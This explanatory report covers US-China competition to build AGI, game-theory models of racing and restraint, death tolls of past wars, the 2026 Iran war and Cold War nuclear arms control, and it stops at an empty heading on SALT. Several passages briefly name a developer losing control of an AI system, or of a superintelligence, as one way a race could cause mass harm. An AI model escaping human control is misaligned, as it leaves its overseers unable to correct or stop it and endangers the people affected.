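# International cooperation to avoid conflict over artificial general intelligence

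## The claim, the parties and the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all of it. Companies in the United States and China are openly trying to build these systems, and both governments treat a lead in AI as a source of national power. Some writers on AI safety argue that this rivalry could become a race in which each side speeds up, and may cut safety work, because it fears the other will get there first, and that such a race could end in mass death. They propose cooperation, meaning any arrangement in which rivals limit, share or coordinate what they do, from an emergency phone line between governments to a treaty with inspections.

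### The claim and its premises

The strongest form of the claim is that anyone who wants to prevent mass death should make cooperation on AGI a priority, both among the developers and among the states and investors behind them, and should start before the rivals harden into something like the two camps of the Cold War. The argument is that wars between great powers have killed tens of millions of people, and a race to AGI would give nuclear-armed rivals a new reason to fear each other and less time to check what they are building. Little of what they want from AGI depends on coming first, since better medicine, new science and economic growth would also arrive on a slower, shared path. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes the core argument that the economic gains are similar whether states pursue AI together or alone, but going alone carries far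 greater risks of conflict and loss of control.

The argument depends on four premises. The harm at stake must be on the scale of past wars. Racing must make that harm more likely than a slower rivalry would. Rivals who distrust each other must be able to make a deal and keep it. And decision-makers in companies and governments must be open to persuasion while it can still make a difference.

Specialists disagree about whether the race itself makes conflict likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the American research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains arguments on both sides. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage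 thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety and security to keep up. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, though, and competitors have obvious reasons to hide their progress.

If racing has little to do with war, the diplomats will have wasted some effort. If rivals cannot keep a deal and one side honours it anyway, that side may end up worse off than if it had raced, which is the possibility advocates of racing have in mind. Calling cooperation a "priority" also implies a comparison with other uses of the same effort. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an early version of the argument, ranked technical research on AI safety higher and suggested international cooperation as a cause for donors who did not want to fund that research.

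Writers also disagree about whether a race has begun. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that technology companies are racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, wrote that despite the talk of a race, they did not think one was under way. If they were right, a race could still be prevented.

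### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable models, and they choose daily between speed and care. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In China, Alibaba is also pursuing more capable systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, in 2025 announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI team towards 60-hour weeks in order to win. Investors pay for the chips and data centres and expect a return, so they lose money from a pause even when the public loses nothing.

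Most of the formal work treats the American and Chinese governments as the players. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country sets the pace and that its companies follow. This simplification matters because either government can keep its promises only to the extent that it controls its own companies. The 2013 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk predicted that powerful militaries would not leave AI research in private hands indefinitely, but private companies still build the leading American models in 2026.

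Other states have far less computing power but still have a lot at stake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) counts Russia, along with China, among the nuclear powers that could see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence.

Each of these parties contains factions with their own aims. Roussel and colleagues call the contests inside a country "nested games". Their example is the American ruling party, which must defend the presidency every four years and may choose what helps it now over what helps the country later. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a related difficulty in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he wrote that leaders may sincerely support a settlement but cannot bind their successors to it.

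### Three ways a race could kill

Brundage's list of what unbridled competition could bring is short: violent conflict, accidents and misuse.

The conflict would be a war between states racing to build AGI. One state would fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and attack the rival's data centres or chip plants while it still could. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence able to defeat a nuclear deterrent would create this motive. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could defeat one, because a nuclear state can use decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its systems off from outside networks, and no attacker could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so the expectation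 of a disarming first strike can start a war even if such a strike is impossible.

An accident can happen without any hostile intent. A developer in a hurry can release a system, or lose control of one, before anyone knows how to constrain its behaviour, and this may harm both the developer's own country and a rival country.

Misuse means using AI to carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. Because AI makes these attacks easier, the attackers may be small groups with no part in the race to build AGI. Fearon regards misuse as a greater danger than war between great powers.

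The death tolls of past wars are a guide to the scale of a war between countries racing to build AGI, but they are of little use for estimating the harm from accidents or misuse, which do not resemble those wars. The three dangers also need different remedies. Two governments could promise not to attack each other's data centres and still each suffer an accident at home. A deal between the two leading countries also does little to prevent misuse if a developer in a third country publishes an equally capable model.

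### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Jervis gave the classic account of how this can lead states that want only safety to threaten each other. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a state has few measures so harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies, and Germany could not ignore this.

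Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he presents as a defence against authoritarian states. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Amodei never discusses how this policy would look to Beijing, which may see it as aggression.

Jervis found a clear example of the reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum argued that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a railway, and would be much worse off if Russia alone built one. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be back where they started. It concluded that, on balance, Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side might.

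### Two games

In the game-theoretic model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose at the same moment whether to hold back (develop AGI at a baseline pace) or to race (go faster and put less into reducing risk). The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the combined harm from war, accidents and misuse.

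The model does not assign values to its variables. This example uses A = 12, B = 2, x = 0.2 and c = 2, chosen only because they give whole numbers. If the United States races and China holds back, the United States' expected payoff is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 − 2 = 8. The same method gives the other cells, which list the American payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 2) | China holds back | China races |
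|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
| US races | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 7 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 2 by holding back. China's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 5 each, though they would get 7 each if both held back.

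Raising c from 2 to 4, while keeping A, B and x the same, reduces the value of winning an unsafe race from 10 to 8.

| Stag hunt (c = 4) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 7, 7 | 0, 6 |
| US races | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing against a rival that holds back now gives a payoff of 6, less than the 7 from joint restraint. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it trusts the other to do so. In Rousseau's original story, the hunters all eat well if everyone helps trap the stag, but a hunter who suspects the others will leave to chase a rabbit is better off chasing one too.

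The switch comes at c = 3. Racing raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does, and that is worth 0.3 × (12 − 2) = 3. If the rival is already racing, both countries incur c anyway, so c doesn't affect the choice and racing is the better reply. If the rival is holding back, racing brings about c, so holding back is better once c is above 3. In general, the threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Much of the disagreement over AGI is about the size of A − B. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks treaties are hopeless, believes that a country that falls months behind could stay behind for good, which makes the gap enormous. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* makes the gap small.

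In this model, fear of disaster never stops a race by itself. Two governments that both fear AGI will still race if each expects the other to. Greater fear does reduce how much trust they need. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 3/c, which is three in four at c = 4 and one in ten at c = 30. This result assumes that a single racer is enough to cause the full harm to everyone. Roussel and colleagues instead tie the danger to how careful the winner was, and find that a state that fears disaster enough will pause even while its rival races.

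*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, derives the same switch from probabilities. Suppose that losing control of a superintelligence is k times as bad as winning safely is good, and that nothing changes if nobody builds one. Then racing against a rival that has paused is worse on average than pausing too once the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning safely is good, and 50% if it is equally bad.

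*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to Hunter Ash, an opponent of slowing AI, who argues that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can own a bomb without firing it. A state that holds off building AGI, he says, has nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats. The essay answers, correctly, that how bad it is to be beaten does not affect which game the two sides are playing. It does affect how much trust the stag hunt requires. If the payoff for holding back against a racer is −20 instead of the 0 in the table above, the confidence a government needs that its rival will also hold back rises from 75% to about 96%. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

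Players who meet repeatedly can escape a prisoner's dilemma by punishing whoever cheats. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once, so there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. Restraint can still last while AGI looks distant if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime.

### Promises and checks

War harms both sides so much that some bargain should nearly always suit them better. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight anyway and found two main answers. First, states hide their strength and resolve and have reason to bluff about them. Second, they face commitment problems, where a deal is hard to make because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, attributed preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from growing stronger,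 to commitment problems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, another LessWrong essay, applies the idea to the period before one state builds superintelligence. That state can promise to be gentle afterwards, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In a stag hunt, it is most of what an agreement needs, because each side wants to hold back if it knows the other is doing so. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is unusually hard to check because its civilian and military uses are often the same, and inspectors would have to look into both a country's economic and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman disagree in the case of a superintelligence project, which they think would be separate from the ordinary economy and easy to tell from civilian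 AI. For now the evidence favours Vaynman and Volpe, since the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the general public.

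## How many people wars have killed since 1914

Advocates of cooperation on AGI compare the harm they fear with the great wars of the last century, so their case depends partly on how many people those wars killed. Estimates differ by millions because many deaths left no record and researchers count different things.

### What counts as a war death

Battle deaths are deaths that fighting causes directly, but the two sources here define them differently. The Correlates of War project, an American academic database used in much of the statistical work on war, counts only combatants. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden also counts civilians killed in the crossfire. Neither includes people who starve after an army burns the harvest or who die of cholera in a refugee camp.

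Those indirect deaths can far outnumber battle deaths. *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2005) estimates that the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed about 2.5 million people between 1998 and 2001, of whom about 145,000, or 6%, died in battle. Comparing one war's battle deaths with another war's total deaths can therefore mislead by a factor of ten or more.

The totals below include civilians.

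| War | Estimated deaths | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–18 | 15–22 million | 9–11 million military deaths; the rest civilians, many from hunger and disease |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 70–85 million | 21–25 million military deaths; the rest civilians, including 19–28 million from famine and disease |
| Korea, 1950–53 | 2–3 million | Soldiers of all sides and Korean civilians |
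| Vietnam, 1955–75 | 1–3.8 million | Vietnamese war deaths; the low figure covers only adults from 1965 |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | 0.5–2 million | Mostly Afghan civilians |

The figure for the First World War leaves out the influenza pandemic of 1918, which troop movements helped to spread and killed perhaps 50 million people. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union lost about 27 million people and China between 15 and 20 million, so together they account for more than half of the deaths. The civilian dead include about six million Jews whom Nazi Germany and its allies murdered. Most counts also include the two to three million people who starved in Bengal in 1943, although no enemy army had occupied the province. Anyone compiling a total has to decide whether to count deaths from such famines.

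### The Cold War's hot wars

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, and almost nobody died in either country as a result of their rivalry. They armed and funded sides in wars elsewhere, and sometimes joined the fighting. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan together killed about 3.5 to 9 million people. About 37,000 Americans died in Korea and 58,000 in Vietnam, and about 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan. These American and Soviet deaths were between 1% and 3% of the total.

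The range for Vietnam is wide even though both ends come from interviews with survivors. *Vietnamese Casualties During the American War* (Hirschman, Preston and Loi, 1995) estimated about a million adult deaths between 1965 and 1975, based on asking a sample of Vietnamese families about relatives who had died. *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia* (Obermeyer, Murray and Gakidou, 2008) estimated 3.8 million violent deaths in Vietnam, based on asking people in 13 countries how their brothers and sisters had died. Across all 13 countries, the second study's method gave about three times as many deaths as databases that rely on news and official reports. Other researchers have disputed how that study scaled up its samples, but the gap is a reason to treat the databases' figures as minimums.

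The historian Paul Thomas Chamberlin estimates in *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018) that more than 14 million people died in the Cold War's conflicts. Some of them would have died without the superpower rivalry, since Korea and Vietnam were both already heading toward civil war before either superpower committed itself. But outside weapons and troops made these wars longer and much deadlier, and most of the victims lived in countries with no say in the rivalry. A race to AGI between the United States and China could also kill people in other countries, even if the two never fought each other directly.

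### The newest figures

The most recent full year, 2025, was one of the worst since the Cold War. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Conflicts involving at least one state killed about 153,000. One-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians by a government or an armed group, killed about 76,500. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500.

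Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), works from the same data and ranks 2025 as the third most violent year since the Cold War. The past five years produced more battle deaths in conflicts involving states than the twenty years before 2021. (The report's abstract gives a total of more than 255,000 for 2025, but the three categories add up to UCDP's figure.)

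Both institutions also stress that eight conflicts between states were active in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in data going back to 1946. UCDP's threshold for a conflict is only 25 battle deaths in a year, so a border clash between India and Pakistan counts the same as the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

The invasion of Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, or 62% of all battle deaths in the 65 conflicts that involved a state. One-sided violence was just as concentrated. It killed 14,200 people in 2024, and Rustad attributes the increase in 2025 to Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after it captured the city of El Fasher.

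### The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April, and The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reported a preliminary peace deal between the United States and Iran in June. Six months into the war, the two sides were still occasionally exchanging fire, according to WNYC's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*.

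Counts of the dead inside Iran differ by a factor of about two. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had recorded 3,636 deaths by 7 April, Arab News reported, and an Iranian government foundation soon afterwards gave 3,468. *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026), by the Kurdish-Iranian rights group Hengaw, covers almost the same period. Nearly all of the difference is in military deaths. Hengaw counted 6,620, while the news agency could confirm only 1,221, with another 714 dead whose status it did not know. Hengaw accuses the Iranian security services of hiding their losses.

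A later official statement supports the higher count. In November, Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026) quoted an Iranian official's combined figure for two wars, apparently this one and the twelve-day war of June 2025. Iran's official toll for the earlier war was 1,060, so the new figure implies more than 6,000 deaths in 2026. Press TV is a state broadcaster, and nobody outside the government has confirmed the official's figure, but the implied 2026 toll is much closer to Hengaw's count than to the government's April figure.

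Most of those killed outside Iran were in Lebanon. The American Conservative put the whole war's toll at nearly 8,000 by late August, including at least 4,350 in Lebanon and 3,500 in Iran. With the higher Iranian counts, the total is roughly 10,600 to 12,100, excluding the fighting in Yemen. BBC Mundo's *Por qué es tan difícil saber el balance real de muertos* attributes much of the uncertainty to governments across the region restricting the internet and the press.

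The Iran war killed few people compared with the other wars in this section, but it matters to the argument about AGI as a recent example of a preventive attack. A main aim was to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme, and The American Conservative judged that the attackers had still not achieved this after six months.

### Why a few wars account for most deaths

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson was among the first to measure how widely wars vary in size. His *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, published posthumously in 1960, covers everything from single murders to world wars, starting in 1820. The two world wars account for about 36 million deaths in his data, around three-fifths of the total. Richardson found that larger wars are rarer, in a regular pattern with no typical size, and that wars break out more or less at random.

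Statisticians call this kind of pattern a power law. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) fitted one to the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War project lists from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07. The share of those wars that reach some larger number of battle deaths, x, is (7,061/x) raised to the exponent minus one, or 0.53. About 7% of them should therefore kill at least a million combatants, and about 2% at least ten million.

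Most of the deaths come from the few largest wars because wars become rarer more slowly than they become deadlier. Wars that kill ten times as many people are about 3.4 times rarer (10 to the power of the exponent, 0.53), so as a group they kill about three times as many people.

This makes the average death toll of past wars a poor guide to future ones. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average, so the average of the wars so far jumps with each new record and never settles. Real wars cannot kill more people than exist, but nothing in the data suggests that the two world wars came anywhere near that limit.

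### Has war declined?

No two great powers have fought each other directly since China and the United States did in Korea. Clauset asked whether this "long peace" is long enough to count as evidence that something changed. He called a war large if it caused more than 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of his list. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, about one every two and a half years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen years.

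The relative quiet since 1945 could be luck, even though it looks like a clear improvement. Clauset simulated many alternative histories in which a new war began about every two years and the size of each was drawn at random from the same distribution. Quiet stretches like the one since 1945 were common in these simulations, and so were violent ones like 1914 to 1939. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

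Clauset's result does not prove that war has not declined, though people often cite it as proof. Large wars are so rare that his test could easily miss a real change. His data also end in 2003, so they leave out the war in Ukraine, whose death toll is several times his threshold for a large war. Including it would make the recent record a little less peaceful than the one he tested.

The best-known case for a real decline is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, which measures deaths relative to the world's population. Battle deaths ran at almost 300 a year per 100,000 people in the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early 2000s. Pinker argues that trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing revulsion against violence made war less attractive. The 153,000 deaths of 2025 come to about 1.9 per 100,000,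 which is well above the rate in the early 2000s but a small fraction of the rate during the Korean War.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected to dividing war deaths by world population, because population growth on another continent then makes a war between two countries look milder. He argued for measuring how warlike states are by how often they use force against each other when they have the opportunity. He found no long decline in that rate over two centuries, although it did drop after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars have become less likely to grow into enormous ones once they start.

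In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) used a much longer record of more than 500 conflicts over two thousand years. They capped the possible toll of any war at the world's population, and tested whether their results would hold if the ancient chronicles contained large errors. They estimate that the true average toll of very large wars is considerably higher than the recorded average, because the worst possible wars are too rare to have happened yet. They also estimate that wars killing ten million people or more are typically well over a century apart, so seventy or eighty years without one is not unusual.

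Pinker replied to Taleb's earlier criticisms that he had described a past fall in violence and had never promised that it would continue. He also has some statistical support. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) reanalysed the same 95 wars, but modelled wars of every size instead of only the largest. It found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely around 1950.

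Pinker is right that people since 1945 have been much less likely to die in battle than people in the thirty years before. But we can infer little from this about the chance of a rare war that would kill more people than all the others, which is the risk in a contest between nuclear powers. Many historians think nuclear weapons are part of the reason for the long peace, but they would also make a war that ended it far worse.

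### The chance of a great-power war

Clauset's figures imply that a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War should occur about once every two centuries. If the risk has stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war in any given hundred years is nearly 40%. This estimate is based only on historical frequencies, so it does not account for nuclear deterrence, the United Nations or anything else new since 1945.

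In *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill cited experts who put the chance of a third world war by 2070 at over 20%. If the annual risk stayed the same after 2070, the chance would reach about 30% by 2100.

Other surveys ask only about nuclear weapons. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) debated each other, then estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a few years at some point before 2100. The median estimate was 8% among specialists and 4% among superforecasters. Good forecasters have earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows how well they can forecast to the end of the century.

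How many people a large nuclear war would kill depends mostly on what happens to food. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia et al., 2022) models how soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, how the cold and darkness would affect crops and fisheries, and how many people the remaining food could support if countries stopped trading it. The paper estimates that a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 warheads would kill about 360 million people through explosions and fires. More than five billion could starve by the end of the second year, most of them in countries that took no part in the war. A smaller war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion.

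The amount of soot is the least certain part of this estimate. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the fires from a limited war between India and Pakistan in more detail and found that much less soot would rise high enough to stay aloft. That war is far smaller than one between the United States and Russia, so the finding may not hold for 4,400 warheads. Assumptions about trade and diet also matter, since governments might ration food, and people might slaughter livestock early and eat the animals' feed. The estimate of five billion deaths describes what could happen if the smoke is as thick as Xia and colleagues expect and people adapt badly.

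### What one percentage point is worth

A rough calculation shows why small changes in this risk attract so much attention. Suppose that a great-power war has a 90% chance of staying conventional and killing 75 million people, about as many as the Second World War, and a 10% chance of becoming a full nuclear war that kills five billion. The 10% is only for illustration. The expected number of deaths, meaning the average over both outcomes weighted by their chances, is

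0.9 × 75 million + 0.1 × 5 billion = 567.5 million.

Lowering the chance of such a war by one percentage point, say from 30% to 29%, then prevents 1% of that number, or about 5.7 million expected deaths. This is about 23 times as many people as organised violence killed in 2025.

Most of these expected deaths come from the nuclear famine. If the nuclear war kills only the 360 million who die in the explosions and fires, the same percentage point accounts for about one million expected deaths. If the war is certain to stay conventional, the figure is 750,000. The estimate varies more than sevenfold with assumptions nobody can test, though even the lowest estimate is about three times the world's war deaths in 2025.

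No war in these datasets began over AGI, and the calculations above would be the same if AGI had no effect on the chance of war or reduced it. Someone who agrees with James Fearon that AGI could not defeat a nuclear deterrent can accept every figure above and still think that a race to build AGI has little to do with great-power war.

The example also assumes the one-point reduction without identifying anything a diplomat, a company or a donor could do to achieve it, so it cannot establish that cooperation deserves priority over other work. An agreement that one side secretly broke might even increase the risk. Even if the risk did fall by a point, no one could confirm it afterwards. Clauset estimates that it will take another century or more to distinguish even the steep drop in large wars since 1945 from chance, and a change from 30% to 29% would be far harder to detect. Evidence that rivals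 can make war less likely has to come from close study of cases in which they tried, and the best documented case is the nuclear arms race.

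## The nuclear arms race and the agreements that limited it, 1945 to 1991

During more than four decades of rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union built nearly all the nuclear weapons ever made and signed a series of agreements to restrain themselves. Their first attempt at an agreement, which was also the most ambitious, failed within a year.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a group of American officials and scientists proposed taking it out of national control. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, owed much to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group assumed that inspections alone could not work, so under its plan a new United Nations body would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The body would spread the plants across several countries so that no single state would have all of them if the scheme collapsed.

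President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. The report had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, but Baruch insisted on them. In his speech to the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He estimated that a state that seized one of the new body's plants could build a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

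Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, a stage at which the Americans would have given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's proposal would have had the Americans destroy their bombs first, in return for a promise.

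The Soviet position did move a little. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) uses Stalin's papers to show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposals failed because the Soviet Union was expected to veto them in the Security Council.

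Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

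### The growth of the stockpiles

The United States had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947. Thirteen years later it had more than 18,000.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 37,000 |

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to official figures from the Department of Energy (2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) estimates that the Soviet stockpile overtook it in the late 1970s and peaked at more than 40,700 in 1986. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that all countries together have built more than 125,000 warheads, 97% of them American, Soviet or Russian.

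These numbers are evidence against the view that treaties ended the race. The Soviet stockpile more than tripled between 1970 and 1986, while the two governments were negotiating limits. The world total has since fallen from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,200 at the start of 2026, but most of the drop came in the 1990s, after the rivalry had ended (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). The Cold War agreements mostly limited missiles and tests and did not limit warheads.

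### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side that the other isn't cheating can leave the inspected side less safe. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat if

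[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which the cheat loses once the other side finds out. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort.

Suppose, for illustration, that S = 10, G = 30 and k = 0.5. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the watcher needs at least a 17% chance of catching it. If the chance of success rises to 20%, the watcher needs at least a 44% chance of catching it, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer watching.

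This gives the minimum monitoring a deal requires. There is also a maximum, because beyond some point the watcher learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would gain from one. If satellites and spies can supply the minimum by themselves, neither side has to admit inspectors and this problem does not arise.

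Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States went to war with Iraq in 2003.

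### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Messages between them were dangerously slow. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered terms.

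In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a hotline, which dealt only with that problem. It used teletype machines because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a conversation through interpreters. It limited no weapons, so neither government had to check the other's compliance or risked anything by joining. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the two leaders used it to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing.

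The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Public alarm about fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Both leaders had wanted to ban all tests, but instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites at least seven times a year. Khrushchev, who suspected them of planning to spy, offered two or three visits. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Satellites, underwater microphones and aircraft that sampled the air could detect the other tests.

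The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the arms race. Both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all of the later tests were underground. France and China refused to sign, and both later tested bombs in the atmosphere.

The crisis very likely helped bring about the two agreements, since it frightened both leaders and the agreements came within a year of it. But danger did not reliably lead to agreement. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the Cold War's false alarms, in which a technical fault or human error looked like the start of an attack, made governments much more open to arms control. Most of those alarms were secret, and nobody had to answer for them in public.

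### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1968 the superpowers both wanted to keep any more countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had already tested a bomb promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

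The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by measuring the nuclear material at civilian plants and comparing it with each government's records. The superpowers could accept this easily because the obligation to admit inspectors fell on other countries. Those countries have complained ever since that the disarmament the treaty called for never happened.

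In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit their spread, but so did alliances and cost. The treaty had a serious gap, because inspectors looked mainly at the sites that governments declared. Iraq, a member, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

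### SALT and the ABM Treaty

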